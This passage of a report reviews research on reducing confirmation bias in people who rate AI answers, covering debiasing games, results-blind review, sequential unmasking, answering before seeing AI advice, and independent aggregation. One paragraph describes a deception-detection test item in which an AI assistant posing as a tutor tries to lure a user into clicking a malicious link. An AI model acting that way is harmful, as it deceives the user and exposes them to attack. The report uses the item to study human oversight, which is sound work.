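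The method goes back to Sirius, a programme to develop games that teach people to recognise and reduce their biases, run by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) compared one such game with a training video. They randomly assigned people recruited in Pittsburgh to one or the other, and 243 completed the laboratory session. Everyone took one bias test before the training and another immediately after, and 196 took a third online eight weeks later.

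The game takes about an hour. The player searches for a missing neighbour caught up in a fraud and makes decisions that tend to bring out bias, such as choosing how to test a suspicion. At the end of each level, experts define the biases, give examples from professional life and suggest ways to avoid them. The player then learns how biased their decisions were and does practice problems, with immediate feedback on each. The video lasts 30 minutes and covers definitions, examples and advice, but it has no practice or personal feedback.

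Morewedge and colleagues measured how often people showed each bias and, separately, how well they could recognise biases in descriptions of other people's behaviour.

| | Game | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in confirmation bias immediately after training, in standard deviations | 1.09 | 0.38 |
| Fall in confirmation bias after eight weeks | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Knowledge of biases before training, out of 100 | 36 | 35 |
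| Knowledge immediately after training | 59 | 69 |
| Knowledge after eight weeks | 48 | 51 |

The video was better at teaching people to recognise biases, but the game reduced their own biases much more. Knowing what confirmation bias is and avoiding it are therefore at least partly separate skills.

Feedback may help because people are poor at noticing their own bias. Most consider themselves less biased than the average person, a tendency called the bias blind spot. Someone who hears that people favour evidence for their own views can accept this and assume it applies mainly to others. A list of their own mistakes from the last twenty minutes is harder to dismiss. Heerma van Voss and colleagues found no correlation between how biased people were on the puzzles and how biased they thought they were relative to others. So asking evaluators whether they need training probably wouldn't identify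 those who do.

The comparison doesn't prove that feedback made the difference, because the game was also longer and possibly more engaging. Length alone probably doesn't explain it, since half the players played only the first level and their overall bias fell by about as much. The risk analysts and students, who had a lecture and a group exercise, improved about as much as the people who watched the video. This suggests that personal feedback may add something, although the participants and tests were different.

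This experiment had no untrained group either, so practice could account for part of the improvement in both columns of the table. Morewedge and colleagues checked whether players had only learned to solve the puzzles in the game. The questionnaire contained six types of confirmation bias problem, and the game taught three of them. Immediately after training, players improved almost equally on the taught types (0.78 standard deviations) and the untaught ones (0.79).

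After eight weeks, however, the improvement was 0.24 on the taught types and 0.65 on the untaught ones. It is hard to see why a lesson's effect would last longer on problems it didn't cover. The untaught problems may become easier with repetition. An untrained group taking all three tests would have shown whether they do. Even if the training caused the improvement, the result shows only transfer from one kind of reasoning puzzle to another, among participants who knew they were taking a test.

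### The racing case as a field test

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether the same game affects a decision that people don't connect with the training. Almost all the graduate students on a business course at HEC Paris volunteered for a free training session, which the school advertised as a way to improve managerial decisions. During the same weeks, a different instructor gave them an unannounced test in class, a version of Carter Racing, the case later used to train the risk analysts. Students who had already played the game formed the trained group, and the rest formed the untrained group.

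Most of the 182 trained students (58.8%) still made the mistake of racing, compared with 72.2% of the 108 untrained ones. Sellier and colleagues describe the trained students as 29% less likely to race, but the difference between these percentages is 13.4 points, a relative reduction of about 19%.

The researchers didn't assign students to the two groups at random, and better decision-makers might have signed up for earlier sessions. The trained students scored slightly higher on a short test of reflective thinking, though the game might have caused that. The difference in decisions remained after controlling for this score, grades and other characteristics. It was larger among the 50 students who played the game within a day before or after the case, where 50% of the trained students raced, compared with 86% of the untrained. These 50 students presumably differed less from one another. The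 checks make selection a less likely explanation, but the groups are small, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance.

The data are compatible with a training effect that lasts and with one that largely disappears within about seven weeks. Among students who played up to 11 days before the case, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of those who played about six or seven weeks before it. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between these figures and concluded that the effect had not faded. But the second group had only 57 students, and its 63.2% isn't significantly different from the untrained group's 72.2% either.

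It is also unclear what the students learned. When they explained their decisions, the trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than the untrained ones (an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it. They also made no more use of temperature, the key to the case. Sellier and colleagues take this last result as a sign that both groups read the case equally carefully. It also suggests that the training made students less eager to argue for racing but no more likely to find the reason not to.

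General caution would produce the same pattern. Sellier and colleagues tested this explanation by controlling for students' confidence in their decisions, and the effect of training remained. But confidence is a poor measure of caution, since a cautious person can be very confident about withdrawing. This case can't show whether training reduced bias or just made students more cautious, because the claim they were inclined to believe was false. A fair test would need a second case in which the tempting choice is correct.

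### Evidence from other researchers

Morewedge and Scopelliti co-wrote all three papers, and Morewedge helped make the game. Independent analysts checked the data from the 2015 experiments and confirmed the results. Their check makes errors in the analysis less likely, but it isn't a replication with new participants.

The most relevant outside evidence is less encouraging. Researchers at the University of Queensland and elsewhere reviewed more than fifty randomised trials, with almost 11,000 participants, of teaching students about cognitive biases. *Change my mind* (University of Queensland, 2025) reports that students can learn to think more clearly and that rapid, constructive feedback helps. But *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, the researchers' post about the review, reports that confirmation bias "proved almost impossible to budge". Even where training worked, the effects were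 modest. The researchers also found that games worked better than lectures, which agrees with the 2015 results.

The studies by Morewedge and his colleagues may look better partly because the 2015 and 2025 experiments had no untrained group, so they couldn't separate the effect of training from the effect of practice. Their game may also be better than most of the courses in the review.

Training seems to reduce overconfidence more easily than confirmation bias. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence, and the review also found that overconfidence responded well to training. This is probably because an overconfident person can improve by being less sure of everything. Confirmation bias can make an analyst's estimate of a risk too high or too low, depending on the analyst's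 prior beliefs, so no single adjustment corrects it.

### From puzzles to AI answers

None of the three experiments involved judging AI answers or recorded what participants believed about a claim before they judged it. The puzzles measure how people choose evidence to test a hypothesis, and the racing case also measures how they weigh that evidence. In both, participants get the hypothesis from the study materials. A participant has no reason to care whether vowels go with even numbers, but a rater may have believed for years that the death penalty deters murder.

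Choosing evidence well should help a rater who has time to check only a few claims in a long answer. Suppose an answer says that a policy reduced unemployment, and the rater agrees. If the rater looks for more places that adopted the policy and saw unemployment fall, they will find only cases that support the claim. Looking at places that didn't adopt it can help show whether unemployment would have fallen anyway. It is unknown whether people trained on reasoning puzzles would make this comparison when they like the answer.

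Developers could instead train raters on the task itself, using AI answers already known to be right or wrong. Raters would first record their beliefs about the topics. Suppose a rater with the same bias as the untreated evaluator in the earlier tables judges 40 answers that match their beliefs and 40 that contradict them, with half of each group true. The feedback would show that the rater accepted 14 false answers that matched their beliefs but only 6 that contradicted them, and rejected 8 true answers that contradicted their beliefs but only 2 that matched. The rater could then learn to be stricter with answers they agree with and more lenient with those they don't. If every practice answer were wrong, the feedback would only teach the rater to reject more.

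To test whether this works, developers could randomly assign half their raters to receive the feedback and have the rest judge the same practice answers without it. Some weeks later, the developers could mix answers of known quality into both groups' ordinary work without telling them, as with the case at HEC Paris, and count acceptances in all four cells.

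## Hiding the conclusion, the result or the source

Blinding withholds the information that triggers a bias, whereas prompts and training rely on evaluators to resist it. The hidden information may be the conclusion of an argument, the result of a study, or who or what produced an answer. A rater could check an AI system's reasoning about the death penalty without seeing which side it supports. A referee could judge an experiment by its methods alone, and a teacher could review a grade without knowing whether a colleague or a computer suggested it. Hiding the conclusion or result addresses evaluators' beliefs about the claim, and hiding the source addresses their beliefs about the AI.

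### Manuscripts with and without results

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, tested whether a study's findings affect what referees think of its methods. He chose 75 referees from a journal of applied behavioural psychology, a field that relied heavily on rewards. Most of its members denied that rewarding children for a task spoils their interest in it. Each referee received a short manuscript about an invented experiment, which tested whether preschool children who had won toys for solving puzzles would still play with the puzzles once the prizes stopped.

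Mahoney gave every referee the same introduction and methods. One group read results that favoured rewards. For another group, he swapped the labels on two curves so that the same graph counted against rewards. He gave a third group no results and told them the editor would evaluate that part later. Two more groups read ambiguous results and mostly recommended rejection, whichever interpretation the manuscript contained.

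| | Agreeable results | Contrary results | Results hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referees who replied | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Average rating of the methods (0–6) | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Average recommendation (0–6) | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Noticed an error in the methods | 25% | 71% | 36% |

The last row concerns an unplanned error. Mahoney had overlooked a misprint that put eight children in the experiment, although the procedure required a number divisible by three. Three of the 12 referees given results that agreed with their views pointed out the error, compared with 10 of the 14 given results that contradicted them. The difference is only just significant, but it concerns a real error, whereas the 1979 death penalty experiment could compare only ratings.

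Five of the 14 referees who were shown no results noticed the misprint. They had less chance to notice it, because the results section contained a second clue, a table with data for twelve children. They still noticed it slightly more often than the referees shown results that supported their beliefs, and much less often than those shown results that contradicted them. With groups this small, neither difference is statistically significant.

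If unwelcome results make referees look harder, hiding the results also removes that extra scrutiny. The imaginary evaluator from the earlier tables accepts 35 of 50 false claims when they are congenial and 15 of 50 when they aren't. Suppose hiding the conclusion brings both numbers to 25, and acceptance of true claims also moves to its average of 37.5 out of 50. The evaluator then accepts ten fewer congenial errors but ten more uncongenial ones, and overall accuracy stays at 62.5%. The training signal would still improve, because the evaluator would no longer approve pleasing false answers more often than unwelcome true ones.

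However, hiding the results may not produce ratings midway between those for agreeable and contrary results. Mahoney's blinded referees recommended the manuscript about as warmly as referees who had seen agreeable results, and significantly more warmly than those who had seen contrary ones. Some of this warmth may have been politeness towards an unfinished paper. One referee definitely recommended publication, provided that the missing sections were as well written as the rest. Another wrote that the only results worth publishing would be a decline among the rewarded children, so hiding the results didn't stop referees from preferring a particular outcome.

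Mahoney suggested results-blind review as a possible remedy, but he saw that it would depend on ratings that were close to random. Across all five groups, agreement between referees about the methods was 0.03, where 1 would be perfect. The referees had expected 0.69.

Emerson and colleagues ran a larger experiment with planted errors. In 2008 and 2009 they submitted an invented clinical trial to two orthopaedic journals, in one version that reported a positive finding and another that reported no difference. According to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, the 210 reviewers were significantly more likely to recommend the positive version. Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions* reports that the reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors in the no-difference version and 0.41 in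 the positive one. They also scored the methods section higher in the positive version, 8.24 compared with 7.53, although the text was the same.

Both experiments therefore suggest that people find at most about half as many errors when they like the result. But preferring positive findings isn't quite the same as preferring findings one already believes, and Emerson and colleagues didn't include a version without results. Neither experiment counted mistaken objections, which referees probably also raise when they are looking for flaws in a study whose result they dislike.

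The preference may also be weaker in ordinary peer review. *Publication bias in editorial decision making*, a study of real submissions, found that the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive results as for negative ones, after adjusting for quality. The 95% confidence interval (0.87 to 1.96) is compatible with both no preference and a large one. Discover's *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* describes a more recent experiment with dummy submissions, in which reviewers preferred significant results, but not by a huge amount. It notes that earlier experiments of this kind generally found larger effects.

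### What fingerprint examiners know about a case

Forensic examiners often learn things about a case that have no bearing on the marks they are comparing. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2005) showed experts pairs of fingerprints that the same experts had earlier judged to be matches, this time with context suggesting that the prints did not match. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* describes this context as knowledge of an erroneous match in an earlier evaluation.

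The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that only one expert still declared a match, three said that the prints didn't match, and one couldn't decide, even though all of them could use their usual laboratory facilities. The study tested only five people, and some of the changes could be ordinary inconsistency between examinations. Context had the opposite effect in an earlier study described in PsyBlog's *Fingerprints, Experts and Emotions*, where students who had seen gruesome photographs of crime scenes were more likely to find a match between ambiguous prints.

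The general finding has much broader support than those five experts provide. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review by Cooper and Meterko, who counted 29 studies in which confirmation bias had an influence, across 14 forensic disciplines.

In a simulated search with facial recognition software, background information and the software's output both misled people. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), participants compared an unknown criminal's face with three candidates. In one task, one candidate had supposedly committed similar crimes before. In the other, the software had supposedly measured how similar each candidate was. The experimenters had assigned both kinds of information at random, yet participants found the incriminated candidates more similar to the criminal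 and picked them more often. All the candidates were innocent, so the 57% of people who picked one in the task with criminal records and the 74% who did so in the task with similarity scores were wrong. Because no candidate was guilty, the experiment can't show whether hiding the information would also have made people miss guilty candidates.

### Unmasking information in a fixed order

An examiner can't work without the suspect's fingerprint, although it is also a source of bias. Someone who has a clear print in view may find its details in a smudged one from the crime scene, and then count those details as evidence of a match. Linear sequential unmasking deals with this by controlling when the examiner sees each piece of information. For fingerprints it works like this:

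1. A colleague removes information that the comparison doesn't require, such as the news that the suspect has confessed.
2. The examiner studies the print from the crime scene alone and records the details that are clear enough to use.
3. The examiner then sees the suspect's print, compares the two and records a conclusion.
4. Any other relevant information follows in a set order, and the examiner records what it changes.

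*Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version of the method that can also guide experts who don't compare two samples. Experts consider information in sequence, starting with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A forensic pathologist, for example, should examine the body before learning anything else about the case. *Biased and Biasing* gives the example of a detective who watches camera recordings before reading what eyewitnesses said.

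The record from the second step shows which details the examiner saw before the suspect's print could suggest them (the next section covers recording a judgment as a remedy in itself). The FBI laboratory moved towards a linear approach after wrongly matching a fingerprint from the investigation of the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. According to *Biased and Biasing*, it did so at least partly because an official inquiry found that circular reasoning had contributed to the error.

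Some forensic scientists object that context makes examiners more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* counters this objection with William Thompson's model of how laboratory decisions affect verdicts. In his model, irrelevant information that leads examiners to declare a match on weaker evidence can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

Both sides can be partly right. Suppose an examiner who sees only the prints reports a match for 80% of pairs from the same finger and 5% of pairs from different fingers. A reported match is then 16 times as probable when the prints come from the same finger as when they come from different fingers. After hearing about a confession, the examiner reports a match for 90% of same-finger pairs and 20% of different-finger pairs. The examiner now misses fewer true matches, but a reported match is only 4.5 times as probable when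 the prints come from the same finger. A jury that hears about both the confession and the match will treat them as separate evidence and so count the confession twice.

Developers who collect verdicts on AI answers are in the jury's position when raters mix their prior beliefs into those verdicts.

### Hiding who produced the answer

Goulas and colleagues' experiment with wrong grades gives an idea of how much developers could gain by hiding the source. The 1,339 teachers, all in Greece, reviewed a grade of 5 out of 10 labeled as either human or AI. The materials marked each of the student's five answers as right or wrong, so teachers could work out the fair grade. It was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were right, and 2 in the lenient version, where one was right.

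When the labelled grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades were on average 1.39 points from the fair grade under the human label and 1.59 points under the AI label. The difference is 0.20 points, or about 14% of the gap under the human label. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the labelled grade was too lenient, the gaps were 1.93 points under the human label and 1.81 under the AI label, which is not a significant difference.

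Removing the words "AI system" would therefore leave most of the error in place. The suggested grade was three points off, and teachers who believed that a colleague had given it corrected only about half of a harsh error and a third of a lenient one. Hiding the suggested grade might help more, if the suggestion held teachers back, but the experiment didn't test this because every teacher saw one. Every teacher also saw a label, so we don't know what they would have done without one. They might have assumed that a colleague had graded the work, or wondered whether a computer had.

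It's also unclear why the label mattered. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect in the harsh case to a belief that the AI was competent. But the teachers rated the AI as less able than the human grader in both cases, with a smaller gap when the grade was harsh. They gave these ratings after choosing their own grade, so the ratings may partly justify a choice they had already made.

Knowing the source can help evaluators too. AI systems make some mistakes that people rarely make, such as citing articles that don't exist, and a rater who knows that an AI wrote the answer can look for them. Developers could keep this benefit while hiding the source by giving raters the same checklist for every answer. If a rater can't check an answer, the reliability of its source may be the best evidence available, and hiding the source would leave the rater with only a prior belief about the claim.

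### Giving people parts of the problem

An AI answer usually contains steps and a final answer, and a rater could check the steps before seeing the final answer. For example, an AI system might answer a question about a company's emissions by finding three figures in a report, converting their units and adding them up. A rater can check each figure without seeing the total. If the total is hidden, a rater who expects it to be low can't accept a wrong figure just because it leads to a low total.

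Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a related arrangement in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They gave online workers the questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was least confident, in one of three ways. Some people worked unassisted. Others saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. For the third group, the model split each question into subtasks, gave people the ones on which its confidence was low, and combined their answers with its own to produce a final answer. The table shows how often the final answer was correct on 122 test questions.

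| | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Model's top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Showing the top two answers raised accuracy by 17 percentage points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5 points, which was not significant. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, noting that people adopted the model's suggestion 61% of the time even when the model was wrong. But people shown the suggestions did no worse on those questions than people working alone, and suggestions can be expected to help less when the first one is wrong. The harm is clearer on 15 of the 191 questions from which the test questions were drawn. On these, both suggestions were wrong and the assisted majority gave a wrong answer, although most unassisted people had been right. On 24 others, one suggestion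 was right and the assisted majority adopted it, although the unassisted majority had not found the right answer.

With subtasks, accuracy was close to that of unassisted people in both columns, and neither difference is significant. In one passage, Xu and colleagues say this is because people answered the subtasks without seeing the model's answers. But they also write that the screen displayed the model's confidence and proposed answer for each subtask, so the only answer participants couldn't see was the final one, which didn't exist yet. The model also answered four-fifths of the subtasks itself, so the comparison provides little evidence about how people judge when they can't see an AI's answer.

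The results for each type of question are more informative, although the numbers are small. Subtasks helped on questions that chain several facts together, where people can look up each fact separately. Accuracy was 55%, compared with 45% for unassisted people and 30% for the model alone. The gain over unassisted people was larger on questions about long stories, from 37.5% to 62.5%, but the model answered nearly all of those subtasks itself and did just as well alone. On graduate-level science questions, the subtask method got one of twelve right, while unassisted people got six. In some of these cases the model was confident about every subtask, sent none to a person, and still gave a wrong final answer.

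The method failed on all 17 questions about deception, which asked participants to decide whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. In one transcript, the assistant posed as a tutor and tried to get the user to click a malicious link. The model divided the question into ten subtasks about gardening, the topic of the conversation. None of them asked about the assistant's behaviour, and people who see only parts of a problem can't notice such an omission.

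### Arguments reveal their conclusions

Mahoney could hide the results of his invented experiment because nobody could tell from the procedure whether the rewarded children had gone on playing. The conclusion of an argument is harder to hide, because its author chose the steps to support it. If an AI answer says that murder rates fell in states that adopted the death penalty and rose in states that abolished it, raters will recognize the conclusion, that the death penalty deters murder, even if someone deletes it.

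Developers could give each step of an argument to a different rater. A rater who sees only the claim that murders fell in one state may still guess which side it supports, but this is harder to guess from a claim about how the police record murders. Developers could also replace the names in an argument with neutral ones, so that the rater reads that outcome B fell in places that adopted policy A. The rater can then judge whether this shows that A caused the fall, without knowing that A is the death penalty. However, the rater can't look up policy A, so someone else would have to check the facts. The rater also can't use knowledge of the subject, such as the fact that policing changed in the same years.

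A rater who checks each step in isolation misses errors that no single step contains. An AI answer could describe five studies accurately and leave out ten that found the opposite. Every step would pass, and the rater would need to know the conclusion to see that the selection was unfair. Sometimes the final answer is the easiest part to check. If an answer says a small bakery emits as much as a steelworks, anyone who sees the total will suspect a mistake in the units, but a rater who sees only one conversion may not.

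Sequential unmasking could preserve these checks. Raters would first judge the steps against their sources. They would then see the final answer and judge whether the steps support it and whether anything important is missing. Last, they would learn which system wrote the answer, how confident it was and what other raters thought. Xu and colleagues didn't test this order. The second stage would still be open to bias, since a rater who likes the conclusion may not look for missing evidence, but raters would already have recorded their verdicts on the steps.

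Developers can test how well the conclusion is hidden by asking raters to guess it after they have judged the steps. On yes-or-no questions with equally common answers, raters who have learned nothing about the conclusion will guess right about half the time. If they guess right nine times out of ten, hiding the conclusion has probably done little to keep their beliefs from influencing their judgments. Developers should also look at the wrong guesses, because raters who wrongly expect a conclusion they agree with may be as lenient as those who have seen one.

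## Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's answer

Fingerprint examiners who use sequential unmasking write down what they see in a smudged print before they look at the suspect's print. Evaluators can similarly answer a question themselves, usually with a confidence rating, before they see the AI's answer. This protects them from being swayed by that answer, because once they have read it, they can no longer tell what they would have thought without it.

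Recording a judgment first doesn't protect evaluators from a false belief they already hold. Suppose a rater wrongly believes that people lose most of their body heat through the head. If the rater records that answer and the AI then gives the same one, the agreement looks like independent confirmation.

First judgments also let researchers distinguish corrective reversals, in which people change a wrong judgment to a right one, from harmful reversals, in which they change a right judgment to a wrong one. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when they should. In 20 of them, people decided in several steps, typically giving an answer, reading the advice and then giving a final answer. Only four showed the advice from the start. A study of whether answering first helps must compare people who answer first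 with people who see the advice from the start, so at most four of the 22 could have tested it.

### Answering before or after the AI

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. The researchers call these cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine for checklists, pauses and other devices that interrupt a quick judgment. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Some participants answered before the AI's suggestion appeared and could then change their answer. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. For comparison, some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some had no AI. The researchers simulated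 the AI and made it pick the wrong ingredient on a quarter of the questions.

When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for the three forcing designs combined. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% under the forcing designs. People without AI found it 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

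The forcing designs also made people less accurate when the AI was right. Across all questions, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so these averages imply that accuracy on the other three quarters was about 67% with forcing and 72% without it. The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting half a minute.

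Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested how the order of human and AI judgment affects diagnoses. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the image, and eight recorded their own diagnoses before seeing it. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

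The AI flagged a finding whenever its confidence reached 60%, which allowed the researchers to compare findings on either side of that threshold. At the threshold, the chance of reporting a finding jumped by 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the AI's assessment immediately, and by 11 points among those who gave their own answer first. The difference suggests that the flag itself influenced the first group, beyond what was visible in the image.

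The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those that differed from the AI's, although the AI was more accurate than they were. On the findings where the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least, those who answered first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the other group. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. These differences are in the expected directions, but the groups were too small to establish them. Fogliato and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments with lay participants. One found a marginal gain from answering first, and the other found no difference.

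The study counted a finding as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had previously examined the image reported it. It therefore couldn't detect errors that most of those radiologists shared.

More recent work suggests that people who have recorded an answer still give in to several AIs that agree. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports two studies in which a total of 348 online participants made predictions, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, read the advice of one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Small panels improved accuracy more than a single AI did, but larger ones brought no further gain. Participants relied too much on AIs that agreed with one another, though a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform.

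Tsuchiya and Baba trained all the AIs for a task on the same 500 cases, and each AI was right on exactly 70% of the test cases. AIs this similar probably share many errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers randomly assigned the number of AIs but not how often the AIs agreed, so the questions on which the AIs agreed may also have differed from the others in other ways.

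### Commitment to a first answer

The radiologists' reluctance to revise could be a side effect of recording a judgment first, because people who have made a decision tend to look for information that supports it. In *Confirmation Bias in Sequential Information Search After Preliminary Decisions*, Jonas, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2001) found that this preference is stronger when information arrives one piece at a time than when people see it all at once. They attribute the difference to commitment, since people who receive information in sequence focus more on their decision. The preference appears even when the decision is preliminary and reversible.

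An evaluator who answers a question and then checks the AI's answer claim by claim is in a similar position. If the two answers differ, the evaluator may look mainly for evidence that the AI's is wrong. If they match, the evaluator may look for more support or stop looking.

*On the Interplay of Data and Cognitive Bias in Crisis Information Management* reports an exploratory study of epidemic response in which 17 participants made flawed decisions based on biased data. They then chose additional datasets, which gave them a chance to discover their mistake, but on average they chose more datasets that supported their decisions (2.94) than opposed them (1.82).

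However, these results don't show that recording an answer creates the bias. Jonas and colleagues compared two ways of presenting information to people who had all made a decision, so they couldn't measure the effect of deciding. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* reports that prior preferences didn't affect which information people selected. People did evaluate the information in favour of the option they preferred, but they did so both before and after choosing. Evaluators who never write down their opinion can therefore still read the AI's answer in a biased way.

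The bias in searching also varies with circumstances. Fischer, Lea and colleagues (2011) report in *The process of selective exposure* that it weakens as the search goes on. *The Path or the Goal?*, by Jonas, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues, compares focusing on the decision with focusing on the information in four experiments, and identifies conditions that strengthen or weaken the bias. An evaluation form could therefore describe the first answer as provisional and then direct evaluators to the AI's sources, without asking them to defend what they wrote. An experiment would be needed to test whether this helps them revise wrong answers without abandoning right ones.

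### Letting a second person settle disagreements

Another possibility is not to ask people to revise their own answers at all. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, evaluated a method of this kind, which they call the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and an AI answer the question separately.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person answers without AI advice, and that answer is final.

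This method is a form of independent aggregation, which combines judgments made without knowledge of one another. Nobody has to decide whether to give up an answer they have committed to. The second person needs to know only how to answer the question, not whether the AI deserves trust.

Berger and colleagues tested the method on more than 41,000 judgments that 1,229 people had made in earlier studies. They calculated what would have happened if every possible pair of people had handled each case. The ten datasets covered skin cancer, colonoscopies, deepfake videos, news headlines, product and hotel reviews, and predictions of whether offenders would be rearrested. For each dataset, the researchers compared the method with people who received the AI's advice and made the final decision themselves.

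In six of the datasets, people judged the cases without advice before judging them with it. When their first answer disagreed with the advice, the disagreement was either left for them to resolve or passed to someone else, and the two approaches were compared. Any advantage of independent aggregation in these datasets is therefore on top of whatever people gained from answering first.

Independent aggregation was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, though in four the 95% interval for the gain included zero. The pooled estimate was 4.45 points, but more than half of the cases came from the rearrest data, where the gain was 5.8 points. A simple average of the ten gains is about 3.4 points. The method needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

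The first judgments record what people believed before they saw the AI's answer, so the results can also be sorted into the four cells used to assess the other remedies. Here, an AI answer is congenial if it agrees with the first person's answer.

| AI answers accepted | False, congenial | False, uncongenial | True, congenial | True, uncongenial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides with AI advice | 100% (assumed) | 20% | 100% (assumed) | 34% |
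| Second person settles disagreements | 100% | 53% | 100% | 71% |

Berger and colleagues assume that people never abandon an answer when the AI agrees with it. Independent aggregation makes this a rule by always accepting an answer that the person and the AI share. All the improvement must therefore come from cases where they disagree, and the method accepts every error they share.

Most of the improvement comes from accepting more AI answers, both true and false. Among uncongenial answers, people with AI advice accepted true ones 14 percentage points more often than false ones. With a second person, the difference was only slightly larger, at 18 points. Independent aggregation thus has roughly the opposite effect to general suspicion, and it raised accuracy because the AI was right 77% of the time on average.

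Independent aggregation is less attractive for catching the AI's errors. It was 10.4 points more accurate than AI advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. If these differences held for other systems, independent aggregation would be less accurate overall than AI advice for any AI that was right less than about 53% of the time.

The method also works less well when people know too little to settle a disagreement. Berger and colleagues compared it with AI advice that came with explanations or other help in 16 experimental conditions. The method was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and worse in three. All three worse results came from a task in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Without help, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so the second person did little better than chance and often overruled a correct AI. People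 who check AI systems that are more accurate than they are could easily have the same problem.

The choice of the second person matters even when people are reasonably good at the task. In the five studies that allowed this comparison, the method did worse than AI advice when the second person came from the least accurate third of participants. With someone from the most accurate third, it did 5.6 to 17 points better than AI advice, depending on the first person's skill. Developers with only a few expert evaluators should therefore have them settle disagreements instead of giving first answers.

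### When the person and the AI make the same mistake

An earlier paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), derives the method's accuracy on yes-or-no questions when all errors are independent. If *h* is the first person's accuracy, *a* the AI's, and *t* the second person's accuracy on disputed questions, the formula is:

accuracy = *h* × *a* + *h* × (1 − *a*) × *t* + (1 − *h*) × *a* × *t*

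The first term covers questions that the first person and the AI both answer correctly. The other two terms cover questions that only one of them answers correctly and that the second person then gets right. Questions that both get wrong add nothing, because the second person never sees them.

Suppose the first person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 75% of the time, and the second person, who settles their disagreements, is right on 70% of the disputed questions. If their errors are independent, the first person and the AI are both right on 52.5% of questions. The second person correctly sides with the first person on another 12.25% and with the AI on another 15.75%. Total accuracy is 80.5%, higher than either person or the AI alone. The first person and the AI are both wrong on 30% × 25% = 7.5% of questions, and nobody reviews these shared errors.

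Now suppose that everyone's accuracy stays the same, but the first person makes every error the AI makes. The AI is wrong on 25% of questions and the first person on 30%, so both are wrong on 25% and the first person alone is wrong on another 5%. The second person sees only that 5% and answers 70% of those questions correctly, which adds 3.5% to the 70% that the AI and the first person both got right. Overall accuracy is therefore 73.5%.

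| Share of all questions | Independent errors | First person shares every AI error |
|---|---|---|
| Both right, accepted | 52.5% | 70% |
| Both wrong, accepted without review | 7.5% | 25% |
| Disputed, second person decides | 40% | 5% |
| Final answer right | 80.5% | 73.5% |
| AI errors corrected | 12.25% | 0% |

When the errors are independent, the method corrects almost half of the AI's mistakes. When they overlap completely, it corrects none, and the second person also wrongly overrules the AI on 1.5% of questions, so the result is less accurate than the AI alone.

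The share of agreed answers that are wrong has risen from 12.5% to about 26%. Someone watching only the rate of agreement would miss this and think that things had improved, because the first person and the AI now agree on 95% of questions instead of 60%, and the developers need far fewer second judgments.

Real data fall between these two cases. In the earlier paper's six datasets, people and AI systems agreed more often than their accuracy alone would predict. The method was less accurate than the AI alone in all six, even where the AI was only slightly better than the average person. It still beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments, so it is a good way to use those judgments efficiently.

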